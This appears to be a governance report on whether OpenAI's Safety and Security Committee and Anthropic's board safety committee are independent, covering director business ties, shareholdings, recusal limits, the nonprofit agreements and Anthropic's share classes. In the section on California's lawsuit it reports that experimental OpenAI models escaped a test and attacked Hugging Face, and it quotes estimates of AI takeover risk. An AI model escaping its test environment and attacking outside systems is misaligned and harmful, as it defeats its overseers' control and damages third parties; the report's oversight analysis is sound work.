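Paragraph 8 of the agreement instead requires SSC members and the PBC's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This duty is stronger than the one Delaware normally places on a PBC's directors, and it would make it hard to defend a launch by arguing that waiting was too expensive.

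It is also hard to enforce, because directors rarely say that they are voting for their own financial gain. The director with $20 million of shares might sincerely conclude that launching without delay served humanity, and neither the director nor a court could be sure how much the $1 million had influenced that conclusion. The 2019 rule avoided this difficulty by taking away such a director's vote.

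Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each. The PBC's own compliance chief gives the training together with outside lawyers. It may help directors recognise a conflict, but it doesn't change their investments.

### The ties of OpenAI's directors

People questioned which directors were independent as soon as California signed the agreement. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* argued that four of the new PBC's eight directors plausibly did not qualify. Altman was an employee, and Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and D'Angelo were in doubt because of their businesses. On that reading, the board lacked the required independent majority from the first day. The article concluded that the attorneys general were apparently accepting the board's own view of whether directors outside management were independent.

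A director may also stand to gain a future job at the company. Fidji Simo sat on the nonprofit's board while it was pursuing the restructuring, then became OpenAI's chief executive of applications. Independence tests usually cover past jobs and would miss a director who hoped for a future one.

In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank CEOs, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both of its boards. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) saw the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027.

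Both banks are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website. With their arrival, Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties. The table combines its list with details from *OpenAI Report Card* and adds how a delayed launch might affect each tie.

| Director | Reported tie | Possible effect of a delayed launch |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | More than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion | Small, unless OpenAI slows down for long enough to need less power and computing |
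| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Sierra waits longer for a better model |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer; has held shares in Cerebras | Poe waits longer for a new model to offer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres | Small, unless the whole industry slows down |
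| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer | Nubank waits longer for better tools |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, a customer | BNY waits longer for better tools |

The critics rate OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15, but accept that it complies if independence only means not working for the company. The PBC's board has nine members, so it needs five who are independent. Three directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, had no ties on the critics' list. OpenAI therefore meets the requirement if at least two of the five outsiders with ties also count as independent.

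Vélez and Vince have the best claim to independence. A large bank can manage without the newest model for three months, and it has a strong interest in preventing the release of one that makes hacking easier, because banks are obvious targets. Taylor and D'Angelo have weaker claims because Sierra and Poe sell products that depend directly on what AI companies release. Even for them, the effect is uncertain. Poe also offers models from OpenAI's competitors, which its customers could use if OpenAI delayed a release. None of the critics' evidence shows that a tie changed a director's vote.

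The critics' count of the whole board is somewhat misleading for the safety committee. Their list includes D'Angelo, but not the other three directors on the SSC after Altman left it in 2024, or Christiano, who joined in September 2026. But Altman's investments matter, because he or someone he chooses makes the initial decision to release a model. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a House committee has opened an investigation of Altman's business dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine them.

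OpenAI's structure page lists every Foundation director except Altman as independent, including Vélez and Vince, but does not explain the standard the company used. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish that standard, and the names of the directors who meet it, in its first annual report on its mission.

No known public document lists the OpenAI shares or options that each director holds. Brockman, who no longer sits on the board, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth close to $30 billion, a figure that had not been public before. A 5% fall in the share price would cost him about $1.5 billion. If OpenAI went public, it would have to publish its directors' shareholdings and many of its dealings with their companies.

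### The case for letting directors own shares

Shares can make directors pay attention. A director paid a fixed $300,000 gets it whether or not they read the test results, while one with $20 million of shares has a reason to read them closely and to challenge a chief executive who is running the company badly.

Owners may also take a longer view if they cannot sell quickly. Suppose the accident that would halve the share price has a 20% chance of happening within five years. For a director who must keep the shares for those five years, launching carries an expected loss of $2 million (20% of $10 million), so paying $1 million for the delay is worthwhile. A director who can sell next year may do so before the accident and avoid the loss. Trading on secret information is illegal, but a five-year ban on selling is much easier to enforce because nobody has to prove why a director sold. Even a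 long ban leaves most of the harm to other people out of the director's calculation.

Equity also attracts able people. OpenAI gave this reason for creating its for-profit arm in 2019 and repeats it to defend the 2025 restructuring, though it was referring to staff, not directors. An expert who can judge a model's abilities could earn far more at an AI company than on its board. Tax records published by ProPublica show that organisations related to OpenAI's nonprofit paid Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann $140,000 each in 2024. Kolter, who joined during the year, received $53,494.

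Even so, the argument is weaker for a safety committee than for the engineering staff. A committee needs about five people, and some, like Christiano, will serve because they think the work is important. If money is the obstacle, the company can pay a larger cash fee.

Business ties have a similar defence. People who run companies that use AI know how customers will use a new model and where it tends to fail. But the committee can get that knowledge by inviting them to speak.

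### Disclosure and cash pay

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. If D'Angelo's colleagues know what Quora would lose from a delay, they can take that into account when he argues against one. But they cannot know how much to discount his argument, and disclosure does not change what he wants. It works best when outsiders can see the information too, because a board that must defend its choices publicly will be more careful about whom it calls independent.

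Someone also has to check for conflicts. In one tax filing, reproduced by ProPublica, OpenAI's nonprofit said it monitored and enforced its conflict of interest policy by having the secretary remind directors and officers of the policy once a year and answer their questions. A stronger procedure would have directors list their holdings every few months and have someone compare the lists with the company's contracts and planned launches.

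Paying directors only in cash stops them from acquiring new shares through their work, so the delay in the first example would cost a newly appointed director nothing. But cash pay does not affect shares that a director already owns, and it also creates dependence on the fee. A professor might miss a $300,000 fee more than a billionaire would miss $1 million, and so be more anxious to keep the seat. A single long, nonrenewable term would remove much of that worry.

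### When recusal stops a committee from acting

Recusal suits a conflict that affects one decision. For example, Altman and D'Angelo could sit out a vote on buying Cerebras chips and still take part in the next vote. Recusal would not work for a safety committee member whose business depends on the company's models, or for a strategic investor's director.

Under Delaware's default rules, a committee needs a majority of its members for a valid meeting, so too many recusals can also leave it unable to hold one. The limits on recusals below assume that members who recuse themselves leave the room and do not count as present.

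| Members on the committee | Needed for a valid meeting | Recusals that stop it from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |

A committee can have trouble meeting even before it reaches these limits. If two of five members recuse themselves, the other three must all attend, so the committee can't meet if one of them is ill.

OpenAI's launches go ahead by default, so a committee that cannot meet in effect allows the launch. A company could instead make launches wait until enough members without a conflict are available. Delaware law also lets boards name substitutes for committee members who are absent or disqualified, but OpenAI has few to choose from. Of the directors the critics assessed, Desmond-Hellmann is the only one without a reported commercial tie who was not already named to the SSC.

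### Selling the interest or giving up the seat

A director can remove the financial interest by selling the shares, which is called divestment. The director could then put the money into a fund that owns a little of every large company. The fund would lose slightly if the AI company's shares fell by 5%, but far more from an accident that damaged the whole economy, so the director's interests would be closer to the public's.

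Selling the shares can be difficult because an unlisted company's shares may have few buyers and the seller may face a large tax bill. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments without telling the owner what they are, helps only after the manager has sold the original shares, because until then the director knows what the trust holds. Former employees of AI companies are among the best candidates for these committees and often hold shares from their old jobs, so a company that recruits them should agree with them, before they join, on a timetable for selling.

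Divestment is not realistic for a director who runs one of the company's customers. Adam D'Angelo cannot be expected to give up Quora for a part-time committee seat, and disclosure would not reduce Quora's need for OpenAI's models. Keeping directors with ties like this off the committee is the better remedy. They can still serve on the board, where their business experience is more useful and safety is only one subject among many.

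Excluding directors with commercial ties would be practical at OpenAI. If Desmond-Hellmann replaced D'Angelo, the SSC could still have five members, none with a commercial tie that the critics have reported. It would lose a technology executive who has been an OpenAI director since at least 2019, longer than any of the others, but it could still ask him for advice.

The same remedy would work for shares. OpenAI could require SSC members to hold no shares or options in the company and to confirm this publicly every year. This would restore the strongest part of its 2019 rule for the committee where it matters most. Anthropic already bars the trustees who elect most of its directors from owning its stock.

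## Does moving OpenAI's committee into the nonprofit make it independent?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had belonged to the nonprofit's board since 2024, when that board still managed all of OpenAI, so it did not move in the October 2025 restructuring. The restructuring gave the business, OpenAI PBC, its own board, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the committee stay with the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation.

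Because the committee stayed in the nonprofit, its members owe their duty to the public, not to shareholders, and two public officials can enforce that duty. The agreements did much less to separate the people who oversee the company from the people they oversee. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, and those nine probably hold three of the committee's five seats.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

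OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects with no control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October. Under state law she represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring.

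The agreement with the California Attorney General has five main terms that bear on the committee's power:

- The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, and it oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them.
- A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
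- On safety and security, the committee's members and the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission.
- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.

The fourth term is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, and the PBC cannot amend that term without the Foundation's written approval. In the hypothetical power grid case, the expected damage from launching immediately was $4 billion, while waiting 90 days cost shareholders $1 billion. An SSC member would have to ignore the shareholders' loss and weigh the expected damage against what the public loses by getting the model three months late.

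OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. That wording leaves directors a lot of room for judgement.

The nonprofit helps most with enforcement. Only shareholders can sue an ordinary PBC's directors over how they balance profit and public benefit, but attorneys general can act against the directors of a charity. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that attorneys general could in principle intervene if, for commercial reasons, the SSC failed to halt a dangerous release. OpenAI must also make senior managers available to Bonta's office every quarter and notify it before materially changing the committee's authority.

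Bonta has already taken OpenAI to court over safety. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the PBC, so the Foundation may have to answer in court for the company it oversees.

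### What the committee's chair can see

The committee's chair is the only member who has to stay off the PBC's board. The California agreement gives the post to Zico Kolter and lets the chair attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees without a vote. The chair also receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, and any other information they get about safety and security.

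These rights partly make up for the committee reviewing a launch only after the chief executive has decided on it. In March, for example, the chair could hear the PBC's board discuss a June launch, then ask for missing tests in April, when a delay would still cause little disruption.

Kolter is a very different observer from the one Microsoft sent, because he owes a duty to the Foundation and its mission and has no rival company to report to. Directors may still speak more carefully in front of him, but hiding their safety concerns from the chair of the SSC would be a more serious problem than any awkwardness his presence causes.

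However, these rights give the chair only the information that directors receive. If managers leave a failed test out of the directors' papers, Kolter misses it too. The agreement also gives these rights only to the chair. OpenAI has made Paul Christiano an observer too but has not disclosed whether he gets the same papers.

### Nine directors on both boards

When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter joined the PBC's board. The two bank chief executives the OpenAI Foundation appointed in July 2026 serve on both boards, while Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September.

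| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the PBC's board | On the Foundation's board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The overlap weakens the Foundation's strongest power, which is to remove the PBC's directors. If all 11 directors vote and a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano need four others to join them, and those four would be voting on whether to remove themselves or fellow PBC directors. Not For Private Gain warned that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company. The power might then mostly protect those directors from OpenAI's large shareholders.

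Sam Altman, the chief executive, is one of the nine. He left the SSC in 2024 but still has a vote on the board the committee belongs to. Delaware boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so he can help choose the people who review his decisions.

The committee has a similar imbalance. Three directors served on it with Kolter after Altman left, and Inside Philanthropy has since named two of them, Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, as members. If the third, Nicole Seligman, is also still a member, Christiano is the fifth, and three of the five sit on the PBC's board. Under Delaware's default rules, those three could let a launch go ahead even if both Foundation-only members objected.

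### Can a director serve both boards?

OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance". Two boards with different members could disagree about who was in charge and leave the company without clear direction. Directors who know the business may also notice sooner when commercial plans are moving faster than safety work.

OpenAI also has a good legal argument. On safety matters, the agreements require both boards to consider only the mission, so a director who sits on both does not face the usual conflict between pursuing profit for one and a charitable purpose for the other.

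But the argument works only when everyone agrees that a decision is about safety. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". Halting a dangerous model clearly counts, but it is less clear whether setting the safety team's budget or promising investors a June launch does. If the PBC's board treats these as business decisions, its directors may take profit into account, and those decisions will limit what the SSC can do later. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The coalition also regrets that the mission-only rule doesn't explicitly extend to lobbying.

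Directors on both boards also end up reviewing their own decisions. Suppose the PBC's board approves a budget in January that depends on launching a model in June. In May, three of the same directors, now acting as members of the SSC, read that the model could help attackers break into power grids. The law requires them to ignore the money, but they approved the budget and may have defended it to investors, and they would have to undo their own plan to halt the launch. This is a milder version of the problem with OpenAI's first safety committee, where employees reviewed safeguards they ran themselves.

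When Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain said this answer ignored the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor may simply have been explaining where the researchers work, but the answer is disappointing from the chair of the overseeing board.

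The yearly training can remind these directors which role they are in. A lawyer who worked only for the Foundation could do more, for example by telling the SSC that the PBC had classed a safety matter as commercial. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel.

The argument based on members' knowledge of the PBC's business is weaker than it first appears. Kolter, the committee's chair, follows that business as an observer, and if that is enough for him, it should be enough for the other members.

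Sitting on the PBC's board also exposes directors to pressure from investors. Shareholders can remove the PBC's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if it opposed a removal, the other side would need about 90% of the remaining shares, which is very hard to get. A director who lost the PBC seat could also stay on the Foundation's board and the SSC. Kolter and Christiano are not on the PBC's board, so shareholders can't put this pressure on them.

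### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would become a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. While leading alignment research at OpenAI, he did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests.

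His old job, which he left in 2021, would not disqualify him as independent under the stock exchanges' three-year tests. No known public document shows whether he still holds OpenAI shares from that time.

He also remains an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's work from his role at OpenAI, but he can still take part in the SSC's decisions.

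Christiano's statements since joining are better evidence of his independence. He wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said his arrival was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). He also said of the AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

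Few directors talk about their own company's industry like this, and he seems unlikely to approve a launch just to please Altman. But he has one of five votes on the committee and one of 11 on the board.

### Did OpenAI meet the October 2026 deadline?

Both states required OpenAI to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025. They worded the requirement differently:

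- California's agreement says that "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair will serve only on that board. ("NFP" is the nonprofit.)
- Delaware's press release calls for at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. It does not use the word "current".

Christiano's appointment, made seven weeks before the deadline, satisfies Delaware's wording as the press release gives it. It also satisfies California's if "current" means anyone on the nonprofit's board at the deadline. If "current" instead means a director who was in office when OpenAI signed, Christiano does not count, and one of the seven directors then on both boards should have given up a PBC seat. None is known to have done so.

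OpenAI's description of its structure supports the stricter reading. OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director "will also transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, but Christiano had never served on the for-profit's board. The company's critics have not insisted on the stricter reading, however. In 2025 Not For Private Gain encouraged OpenAI to appoint someone new with relevant expertise, and linked that advice to the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is harsh about most of OpenAI's record, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, "but just barely".

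Neither attorney general appears to have issued a public ruling. OpenAI probably met the deadline, since even its critics interpret the California agreement in OpenAI's favour.

The stricter reading could have given directors who served only the Foundation a majority on the committee. They would have held three of the five seats if OpenAI had appointed Christiano and also taken one of the SSC's other members off the PBC's board. OpenAI could still do this. Taking Nakasone or Seligman off the PBC's board would remove one of its only three directors for whom the critics list no commercial ties, and the PBC needs a majority of independent directors. Taking D'Angelo off instead would avoid that problem, but the committee would still include a member with a business tie.

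### The Foundation's financial interest

Even a director who served only the Foundation would be working for one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. A delay that cut the share price by 5% would have cost it $6.5 billion on paper, far more than any single director was likely to lose. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting *The New York Times*, gives a more recent figure for the Foundation's wealth.

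The mission-only rule may not remove this interest. It bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's. But the Foundation spends its money on things like curing diseases and protecting society from AI risks, so a director could argue that a higher share price serves the mission.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. Like the options in the earlier example, a warrant can reward risk. The concern seems stronger for a long slowdown than for a single launch, since delaying a launch by 90 days should have little effect on the share price after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring.

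### How supporters and critics judge the arrangement

Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the concessions ensure that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI describes its arrangements as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

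Some critics saw some merit in the deal. Not For Private Gain called it "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Obsolete described it as a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on profit caps, the old limits on investors' returns.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that the SSC had formally requested two delays, which is some evidence against Weissman's claim. A year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

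Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the deal with different arrangements. The deal gives the nonprofit far more control than the 2024 plan would have, but less than it had when it managed the entire business. Neither comparison shows whether the committee is independent. The committee's legal duty is independent of shareholders, and none of its known members works for OpenAI, but most of them probably also help direct the company whose launches they review.

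### The unpublished documents

OpenAI has to send California's attorney general a copy of the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, but it has not published the contract. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "an effective approval right" means that a launch must wait for the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a right to object, but the framework predates the restructuring and the company has not updated it to reflect the agreements. The California agreement says only that the right will be "consistent with current practice", and nobody has publicly described that practice.

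The resolution that defines the committee's powers is also unpublished. The nonprofit's directors adopted it on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the committee's new membership. The California agreement quotes only one phrase from it, about overseeing and reviewing safety and security practices. That phrase does not show whether the committee can order a test, stop a training run or intervene when the company is using a model only internally. The last two powers matter because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

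Not For Private Gain asked for the resolution in November 2025 and again in September 2026. It also wants the PBC to explain how the SSC has used its authority in the PBC's first annual report on its mission. That report had not appeared when the coalition wrote in September.

### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). On paper, the Foundation's control should survive a listing. Its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and selling ordinary shares to the public would not affect that power. The PBC also generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create other shares that can vote on directors.

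The Foundation could give up its Class N shares, perhaps because investors would pay more for a company without them. Its board would decide, and directors who also serve the PBC hold nine of the 11 votes. The Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to charter changes that materially weakened its rights. The agreement does not give Attorney General Bonta a veto, although he could go to court.

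A listing could also make the PBC's directors a little easier to remove. If new shares reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to 20%, removing a director against its wishes would require about 83% of the other shares, down from 90%.

Because the Foundation appoints all the PBC's directors, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company. The stock exchanges would then not require an independent majority on its board, though the California agreement still would.

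Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would also survive a listing. Listed companies generally have to file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a listing could make the approval contract public.

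## Can a trust without shares keep Anthropic's committee independent?

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a controlling nonprofit. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but elect most of its directors. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders gained a special share that carries just over half of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders.

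These arrangements keep Anthropic's board safety committee, which the company calls its safety and risk committee, well separated from outside investors. They do much less to separate it from the founders, who run the company.

### From the trustees to the committee

The trustees' influence reaches the committee in four steps:

1. The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.
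2. The trust holds the only Class T share, which has no financial value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, which means four of the seven directors.
3. The board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a White House official in Donald Trump's first term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.
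4. The committee helps the board oversee safety, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases.

The trust appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, and Anthropic said that the trust's appointees now held a majority of the seven board seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), shareholders had elected three directors: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The trust must therefore have appointed the other four, including Liddell, although Anthropic did not announce who had appointed him.

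Neither committee member works for Anthropic, and the founders cannot vote either of them off the board. So a member who argued against a launch would have less to fear than a director whose seat depended on the chief executive.

Their financial independence is harder to judge. KSL does not mention whether either man owns Anthropic shares, but technology companies often pay directors partly in shares, so the two men may well own some. Liddell was once chief financial officer of Microsoft, which sells computing to Anthropic, but he left too long ago for that tie to count under the stock exchanges' three-year tests. Novartis could use models that speed up drug research. If it is a large Anthropic customer, Narasimhan has the same kind of tie as the two bank chief executives on OpenAI's boards.

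Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has spent more than two decades in medicine and global health, and drug companies are used to proving that a product is safe before they sell it. Liddell has run the finances of three very large companies. Both should be able to spot a flawed argument, but they will need help to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound. Two members of OpenAI's committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, could judge that for themselves.

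The committee also has only two members. Under Delaware's default rules, both must attend for it to meet, and both must agree for it to act. If Narasimhan had to recuse himself because of Novartis's dealings with Anthropic, Liddell could not act alone.

A deadlock would not stop a launch, because the committee seems to have no power to halt one. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board at all. If the committee's members disagreed, the other directors would simply receive no recommendation.

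### The empty seat on the board

The trust's appointees held a majority of the board for only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. No later replacement is known.

Without Kreps, the board had three trust appointees (Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings) and three directors elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over the 90-day delay in the power grid example, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of launching, unless his colleagues accepted that his wish to launch was a conflict.

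The prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which is true even if the fourth seat is empty. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

The trust can solve this problem at any time by appointing a director. Even then, its four directors could outvote the other three only if they all agreed. They have no duty to vote together, and any of them may sincerely think the chief executive is right.

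### The trustees

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026.
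- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security, and who joined in October.

The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined in January (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer listed.

The prospectus says the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four is known mainly for work on that subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be enough for choosing directors, since Bernanke does not need to understand a model's test results to recognise someone who does. But so far the trust has not put an AI safety specialist on the board either.

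The trustees have no shares, but they could lose the income they get from the role. The reporter Cory Weinberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, wrote that Anthropic pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Their terms last one year, so each trustee needs the support of the other trustees every year to stay.

### What the trustees could do about a dangerous launch

Trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to Weinberg. They also receive the company's risk reports. But the prospectus denies them authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

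Their veto under the Responsible Scaling Policy applies only to cases that rely heavily on the risk from other companies' AI. The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

For any other launch, the trustees would have to work through the board. Suppose they learn that Anthropic is about to release the model that could help attackers break into power grids, and that the trust's directors see no problem. The trustees could replace those directors with four new ones, who could then vote to delay the launch or dismiss the chief executive.

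This is a powerful threat but a clumsy way to get 90 days of testing. The trustees would have to find four people willing to join a board during a crisis, who would then have to master the evidence in days. The model might be on sale before they finished. OpenAI's directors also had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they could not keep him out. The trust's power is better suited to dealing with a pattern of bad decisions than with a single one.

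### Investors with money but few votes

The prospectus divides Anthropic's shares into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
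| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including for three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares deal with strategic investors more neatly than anything at OpenAI. Amazon and Google can profit from Anthropic's success, but they have no ordinary vote on its directors. Their shares generally turn into voting Class A shares only when they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer, who then holds the votes.

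Financial investors have also lost influence over the board. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares could choose a director, and Razavi held that seat. The founders' share now dominates the election of all three directors the trust does not choose. If Razavi stays on the board, her seat will depend more on the founders than on other investors.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits that came with the prospectus. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom, a chip company, has committed $42 billion through loans that cover Anthropic's rent for chips. The companies that sell Anthropic its computing power are therefore also its lenders and shareholders.

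A delayed launch could make Anthropic miss a revenue target and so lose some of Google's money. How likely this is depends on the targets, which the company redacted. If a 90-day delay put even a tenth of the $30 billion at risk, the directors would care more about that than about a remark from a board observer.

Anthropic is in a better position to resist pressure than OpenAI was in 2023. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. But he estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash, so it will need its partners' goodwill or a great deal of revenue.

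### The founders' majority

The Class F share belongs to a company that the Amodeis own with five other co-founders: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote. They also own Class A shares, so their total is somewhat higher. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have also irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote them.

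The founders can use their majority only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders back a candidate for the board, three oppose her and one abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes are for her, 70% of the Class F votes are too, and she wins.

For now, Dario and Daniela Amodei can't decide the founders' vote alone, because they have only two of the seven votes and need two allies. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If exactly three remained and two of them were the Amodeis, the siblings could together control half of Anthropic's general vote.

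The founders also have a financial interest in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. He puts the 846.8 million shares that Anthropic's new charitable fund received at about 5% of the company, which implies that each founder owns around 1.4%. That stake is worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the listing. A safety delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost each founder about $1 billion on paper.

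Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this wealth. A founder who kept the pledge would personally bear about $200 million of that loss, and charities would bear the rest. The pledge weakens the motive for personal gain but may replace it with a more respectable one, since founders could tell themselves that a higher share price would pay for more vaccines.

### Who helps choose the directors

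Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, chairs the company's board and sits on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which helps pick board candidates. The stock exchanges' exemption for controlled companies permits this. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the power over the board held by the trust, which was designed to keep the board independent.

The damage is limited because the nominating committee cannot elect the trust's four directors. It could still suggest names to the trustees, who would probably listen.

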